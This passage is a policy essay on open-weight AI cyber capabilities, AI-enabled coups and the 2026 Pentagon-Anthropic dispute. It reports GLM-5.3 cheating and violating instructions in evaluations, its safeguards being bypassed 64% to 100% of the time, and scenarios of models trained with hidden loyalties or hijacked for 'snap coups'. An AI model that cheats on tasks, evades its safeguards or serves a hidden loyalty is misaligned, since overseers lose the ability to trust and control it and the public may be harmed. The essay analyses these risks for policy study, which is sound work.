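AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities.

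Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. An AI governance researcher in Beijing told the reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese company had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The delay set a useful precedent, but in the illustration above, even the fast software company could fix only about a tenth of its flaws in two weeks.

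On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks (results summarised by Vonk). In one test, which used known bugs in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small if the attempts were independent. In a harder test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

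In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious users, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

Nathan Lambert replied a week later. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, he observed that more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. This is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no records with its developer. Victims may not discover an attack for months, and they may never learn which model the attacker used.

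A stronger reason for doubt is that the threat also depends on the skill and computing resources of whoever uses the model. Webster points out that when Mythos alarmed people, a skilled team with Anthropic's computing resources had been using it to look for flaws. A criminal with the same model may lack both the skill and the resources. The browser experiment counts somewhat against this, since the researcher barely had to supervise the model, but still knew what to ask for and how to judge the result.

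Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is less impressive outside its speciality. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes evaluations by the security company Irregular in which the model carried out multi-stage attacks but also cheated and violated its instructions. Epoch AI's broader measure of hacking ability put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier, a larger gap than Anthropic's comparison with a model from April suggests. Z.ai seems to have caught up fastest in the skill it trained for. A nonproliferation policy can still fail if a model has one dangerous skill and is mediocre at the rest.

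### Attack and defence in late 2026

In June 2026, security officials from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). They were at least partly right by November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access.

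This is better evidence than Lambert had in early October, and it weakens his argument. It doesn't show how much of the rise came from open weights, because attackers also used resold access to get round restrictions on hosted models. The centre also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. If so, governments could prevent more harm by getting organisations to install updates than by delaying the next open model.

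Defenders have also gained a lot from AI. Joshua Saxe, who formerly led work on AI security at Meta, argued on ChinaTalk in September that AI had so far favoured defenders, partly by helping them find bugs in bulk. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, and told The Next Web that hospitals cannot adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

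The figures on software flaws give some support to both sides. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, the same share as before, but because the total more than doubled, the number exploited did too.

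Security fixes can even help attackers for a while. Epoch AI found in October that AI could turn published fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, because a fix reveals where the flaw was. Companies that publish their fixes will have to deliver them to users much faster. Saxe concluded in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, written in July, that policy has to move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models.

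Restriction can still help by delaying wider access. Holding back Mythos Preview gave its users about five months before a comparable open model arrived, and they found thousands of flaws in that time. Such a delay helps most when governments and companies pay people to fix the flaws. Amodei expects a defence against an engineered virus to take years, which strengthens the case for delay in biology but also makes delay less reliable as protection.

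### When misuse becomes a problem between states

Most misuse of AI by small groups does harm without threatening strategic stability. A gang that locks a hospital's computers gives no nuclear power a reason to think it would gain by striking first. A terrorist group that released a dangerous pathogen might kill more people than many wars without changing any state's ability to retaliate. Governments have good reasons to prevent both, but those reasons concern public safety rather than strategic stability.

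An attack carried out with an open model could raise the risk of nuclear war if a government wrongly blamed it on a rival state. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, a criminal group uses an open model to shut down part of the American power grid. Officials in Washington might mistake this for the start of a Chinese attack. American nuclear policy has left room for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China would have reason to fear a nuclear strike even if it had done nothing.

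Open weights make this mistake easier. The developer of a closed model can search its records for the account used in an attack, but a privately run copy of an open model leaves the developer no such records. Investigators also can no longer treat a very sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it.

An invented example shows how misleading an attack's severity could become as a clue to who carried it out. Suppose that in a given period a rival state would carry out one severe attack and small groups would average 0.1. An official who blamed the rival for every severe attack would be right ten times out of eleven. If better models raised the small groups' average to four, the same official would be wrong four times out of five. The danger is greatest while the models are spreading and officials still assume that severe attacks come from states.

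Webster describes a milder version of the problem. He expects that if people blamed a Chinese model for a cyber catastrophe, China's reputation would suffer, as it did over Covid. He is writing about recriminations, not military retaliation, and the ordinary attacks that the British centre described fall far short of anything that would provoke retaliation. Misattribution could plausibly lead from misuse to war, but so far this is a hypothesis.

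Saxe expects governments to adapt open models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful cyber weapons. This would increase the number of suspects after an attack, and a smaller state might hope that investigators would blame someone else.

Restricting the most dangerous releases would reduce how many people could cause such an incident, at least for some months. Nuclear powers could also agree to exchange evidence about a serious cyberattack before responding to it, and keep a channel open for denials that come with proof. These two measures would still work after the weights were public.

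## Who would check a government that controls advanced AI?

A government that can keep others from obtaining dangerous AI models may end up controlling the most capable ones itself. Opponents of oversight fear that a state could take control of AI to keep the peace abroad, then use it to escape limits on its power at home. People have long had the same fear about armies and police forces, but soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, and AI systems might not.

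### Why rulers have needed other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, describes in detail how advanced AI could weaken the checks on a government. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, strike or talk to a journalist, so power is spread through society, but advanced AI could remove the need for them.

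One example of refusal is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973. President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. A third official carried out the order, but the resignations caused an outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency.

Some invented numbers show what AI could change. Suppose an illegal order needs 50 people to carry it out, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

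1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

If obedient AI systems take over 45 of the jobs, only five people are left who might refuse, and the chance that someone refuses and exposes the order falls to 23%. But the AI systems may all be copies of one model, so they would probably all obey or all refuse. If that model had a 90% chance of refusing and exposing the order, the overall chance would return to 92%. The chance of exposure therefore depends heavily on how developers train the model and who can change it afterwards.

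Real people influence one another, so the example probably overstates how well they protect a country. Coups often succeed because the plotters convince everyone that they have already won. AI could make this easier too. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, a plotter who hacked it could use it to tell all of them at once that the army supported the coup.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways a small group could take power. A head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders. A company's chief executive could have AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, and each generation would pass that loyalty to the next until one controlled an army's weapons. Or a few people could keep the most capable models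 for themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

These scenarios need AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, including robots that can replace soldiers. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a human expert. The range is wide because estimates of the human brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000.

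Other dangers do not involve robots. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could watch far more people and enforce minor laws strictly against its opponents. It might also come to rely more on taxes from AI companies than on taxes from citizens, as some oil states rely on oil revenue, and so have less reason to keep citizens satisfied.

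Automation also creates a risk for the ruler. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack could let the attacker seize control of an automated army. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which an engineer or a hacker with a hidden way into a superintelligent system turns it against the government that built it.

### States, companies and the two together

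Power over AI could become concentrated in a state or in a few companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts similar results in both cases, because individuals lose control of their lives. But the two have different weaknesses, since a state can use its police, courts and army to prosecute a company's executives and seize its data centres, but for now has to get its models from companies.

If a government and a leading AI company worked closely together, they would have little reason to restrain each other, since each would supply what the other lacked. A president wouldn't have to nationalise the company if its chief executive was already willing to help.

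Officials could also lose power to their suppliers without anyone planning it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a failure of civilian control in which officials still sign the decisions, but AI infrastructure determines which options they have. Voting those officials out could then change much less than voters expected.

### Regulating models and owning them

The danger of abuse depends heavily on what kind of control the government has.

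| Government power | What it gains | How it could abuse this |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring disclosure | Information about models and safety plans | Putting pressure on companies whose weaknesses it knows |
| Testing before release | Early sight of new models | Using their abilities before anyone else can prepare |
| Licensing or halting | A veto over companies | Favouring loyal companies or punishing critics |
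| Buying AI for its own use | The use of models, on agreed terms | Forcing suppliers to drop those terms |
| Owning the developer | The models, the staff and the training process | Training models to obey its leaders |

A regulator that can halt a model can stop everyone from using it but can't order it to spy on anybody, as an owner could. The argument about coups is therefore much stronger against state ownership than against inspection. Davidson and his co-authors themselves want governments to oversee frontier developers more closely, and suggest that the law could require approval before some dangerous projects begin.

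"AI-Enabled Coups" opposes a single national AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, whereas the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI. The paper argues that nobody outside such a project would know enough to check its models for hidden loyalties. The army and the civil service would also depend on one supplier, so a single flaw or betrayal could affect both. The paper accepts that a single project might reduce racing and protect models better from theft, so a government that feared those dangers most could still reasonably choose one.

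Regulation can also turn into something closer to government ownership. A government could refuse licences until only one cooperative company was left. It could exempt its own projects from the rules and keep abilities it denied to everyone else. Whether a licensing law covers the government's own use of AI may matter more for protecting liberty than how strictly it treats companies.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

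In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to remove limits on how the military could use its Claude models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses".

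Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI made possible. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

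Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". He then formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts.

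Judge Rita Lin of the California court issued an injunction against the government on 26 March but left the department free to drop Claude and use other suppliers (Lin, 2026). In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's whole written case was a four-page memorandum. The official who wrote it had told Anthropic, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

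On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, upholding it by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted that models with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who denied that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law covers.

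On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

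The two courts disagreed partly about the source of the risk. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The appeals court worried about restrictions built into the model, which would work without any further action by the company. That worry is reasonable, but the department tests each new model before using it and could reject one that refused requests too often.

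The dispute with Anthropic gives some support to people who distrust government oversight. Officials acted against the company through purchasing rules, before Congress had passed any licensing law for AI. If the same officials had also issued licences, they could have threatened Anthropic's sales to other customers, and outsiders would have struggled to tell a safety decision from a reprisal. But leaving AI unregulated would not have protected the company, since officials were able to act without a licensing law.

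### The case for public authority

Supporters of oversight can answer that somebody has to control these systems, and that without public authority the heads of a few companies will. Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives applies well beyond the army. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company, and another company might set worse limits than Anthropic did, or none.

America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the military version of this argument. The institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, says that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or change a critical technology is dangerous even if it means no harm. A defence official said Anthropic had suggested the department could phone the company for permission to make exceptions.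 No army could rely on that during an attack. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

This is a good argument against letting suppliers run a war. It is a weaker answer to the fear of a coup, because officials who answer to the president offer little protection if the president leads the coup. Public authority is safer than private control only if other public bodies can overrule the head of government.

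Supporters of oversight also doubt that spreading AI widely would keep anyone from dominating, since a government or large company can run far more copies of the same model than a citizen can. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, because safety depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

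### Secrecy and oversight in the nuclear programme

The United States has built a powerful technology in secret before. The wartime atomic bomb project cost about $2 billion, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, agreed in 1943 not to investigate the project. He received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. By then Soviet spies knew far more about the bomb than most of Congress did. The project employed more than 100,000 people, but a secret project that used AI systems as researchers could need very few people who might report wrongdoing.

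Congress took more control after the war. A 1946 law put nuclear energy under a civilian commission and created a joint congressional committee, which the commission had to keep informed. This oversight was much stronger than anything Congress has for AI. But the commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and critics thought the committee had become a promoter too. In 1974 Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies. A government that owned an AI developer would have a similar conflict of interest if it also judged whether the developer's models were safe.

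Secrecy also hid abuses. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors connected with the programme injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, almost all without their informed consent. A 1947 memorandum told officials to withhold documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The public learned most of the details only in the 1990s.

Civilians kept control of nuclear weapons, but this offers limited reassurance about advanced AI. Nuclear weapons are of little use for watching citizens or running a ministry, so presidents had little chance to use them to gain power at home. The safeguards also mainly constrain the president's subordinates. Two officers must act together to launch a missile, but nobody can legally veto a president's order.

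### Which safeguards have been tried

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that legislatures and courts oversee any central AI project. Congress had already limited one of the laws that Hegseth used by requiring the department to explain in writing why nothing milder would work and to notify several committees. Hegseth's letters to the committees did not say what milder measures the department had considered. The punishment had already begun by the time the department conceded that it had made procedural errors.

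Congress may add more specific limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress toward them in July. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include limits in the annual defence bill. The three frontier AI bills pending in December deal mainly with companies.

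Courts have done more, but they defer to the government most when it is at war. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. Davidson and his co-authors expect leaders to deploy loyal AI with the least scrutiny during wars and emergencies.

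A court also can't act until somebody sues. Anthropic knew what the government had done to it and could afford lawyers, but a person under secret surveillance may not know about it. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was watching them.

Using several developers protects a government from any one company's hidden loyalties, because it can use one company's models to check another's. It does less to restrain the government itself, which can turn to another supplier when one refuses. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised concerns like Anthropic's, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal would have been harder to get around, but the government would also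 have had more reason to force it to comply.

Limits on what models may do can be set by contract or by training. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes contracts as promising because a government cannot rewrite a company's terms by itself. The 2026 dispute weakens that case, because the government could still punish Anthropic for keeping its terms. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its limits and could not see how the department used Claude, so the limits would have worked only if the department had chosen to respect them.

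Training a model to refuse illegal orders would be harder to evade, at least for a government that only rents the model, since one that owns it can train the refusals away. The rules are also hard to write, because officials may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis and can give the model false information. No public case yet shows whether trained limits would hold against a determined government.

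Outside auditors could check for tampering if they had enough access. Davidson and his co-authors cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, who hid an objective in a model and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. An auditor with only an ordinary user's access may therefore miss a hidden loyalty.

Governments have done little to make their use of frontier AI transparent. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to tell their own staff, independent auditors and legislators from all the main parties what their models can do and who is using them, and to give the public an edited version. The Trump administration has not even published the framework it uses to review frontier models.

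Another proposed check is sharing decisions with allies, but if this depends on a secret promise between leaders, their successors can easily drop it. The United States shared decisions with Britain and Canada under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which gave Britain a veto over the use of the bomb. Most of Congress did not know about the agreement. In 1946 Congress ended most nuclear cooperation, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948.

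Some limits on a government's power at home could also reassure its rivals. Davidson and his co-authors propose that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. This rule would also make it harder for one leader to order a surprise attack with those forces, so a foreign government would have its own reason to want the rule if it could tell that it was enforced.
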